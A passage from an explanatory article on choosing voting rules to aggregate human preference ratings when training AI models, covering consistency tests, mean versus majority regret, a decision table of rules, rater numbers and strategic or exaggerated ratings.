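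A rule that ignores the ratings and always returns the same order is perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all raters alike and all responses alike. They also prove that two other reasonable requirements conflict with the ones their method meets. Checking whether any perfectly consistent choice exists can take impractically long in large cases, but random splits give a workable approximation.

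The bigger limitation is that steady results can be steadily wrong. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A to B by one point and 20% prefer B by eight, so B's average is 0.8 points higher. A developer draws panels of five:

| | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two panels agree | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of five raters | 33% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Majority of five raters | 94% | 89% | 0.75 |

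Majority vote is steadier because it nearly always ignores the minority, so the consistency test selects it even though its regret is almost three times as high. The test also can't detect shared mistakes. If most raters favour long answers out of habit, or a tenth exaggerate, both halves of a random split will usually have the same problem.

So the test is most useful when raters are trying to judge the same thing and disagree because of errors. When they want different things, the test can help a developer choose between rules that already treat the minority acceptably.

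### A procedure for choosing

Developers can narrow the choice by checking four things in turn: how comparable the scores are, how many raters judge each item, what those raters stand to gain, and whether a minority might care far more than everyone else. These are reasonable starting points for common situations:

| Situation | Starting choice |
|---|---|
| Honest raters with comparable scores | Mean |
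| Scores that aren't comparable, or many comparisons per pair, and a varied set of responses | Borda |
| The same, but with many near-copies among the responses | Ranked pairs or a maximal lottery |
| One comparison per pair | Bradley–Terry fit on the current model's own responses, or Nash learning |
| Raters with a stake in the result | Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the mean of normalised scores |
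| A minority with much more at stake | Scores or graded comparisons, with a penalty for unequal results |

To check whether scores are comparable enough, the developer can calculate the winner from raw scores, range-normalised scores and standard scores. If all three give the same winner, the mean is safe to use despite ordinary differences in scale. If they don't, the developer may be able to resolve the disagreement by anchoring the scale more clearly or asking raters how strong each preference is. If that fails, a ranking-based rule is better, because the scores are less precise than they appear.

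The number of raters determines how much the finer differences between rules matter. When people are about evenly split, the majority margin among n raters has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.45 with five raters, 0.2 with 25 and 0.1 with 100. A three-to-two vote has a margin of only 0.2, so it is weak evidence of what most people want. With so few raters, deliberating between minimax and ranked pairs would be a waste of effort, and buying more ratings for the prompts where the rules disagree would help more. With only one comparison per pair, there is no majority to count, and the choice of which pairs to show raters matters more than the choice of rule.

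With paid contractors, who have little reason to misreport, protection against strategic ratings isn't worth losing much average utility. It matters more with users who want the model to favour their product or their politics. Full strategyproofness usually sacrifices far too much utility, but the developer can limit each account's influence and check for a Condorcet winner before using the mean, which barely reduced efficiency in the simulated elections.

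Protecting against exaggeration conflicts with protecting minorities. In the 80/20 example, B has the higher mean score in a large panel because the minority's eight-point preference outweighs the majority's one-point preference. Suppose the minority really prefers B by only one point and has exaggerated. The scores are the same, but A is better by 0.6 points on average. Any rule that uses only these scores must select the same response in both cases, so it either lets exaggeration succeed or overrides a minority that cares strongly.

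A developer who faces this conflict needs evidence from outside the vote. The developer could ask new raters from the same minority, who have no reason to think their answers will affect the model, to score the same responses. If they also prefer B by about eight points, the strong preference is probably sincere. For prompts where a bad answer could seriously hurt someone, the developer can first set a minimum standard and then hold the vote only among responses that meet it.
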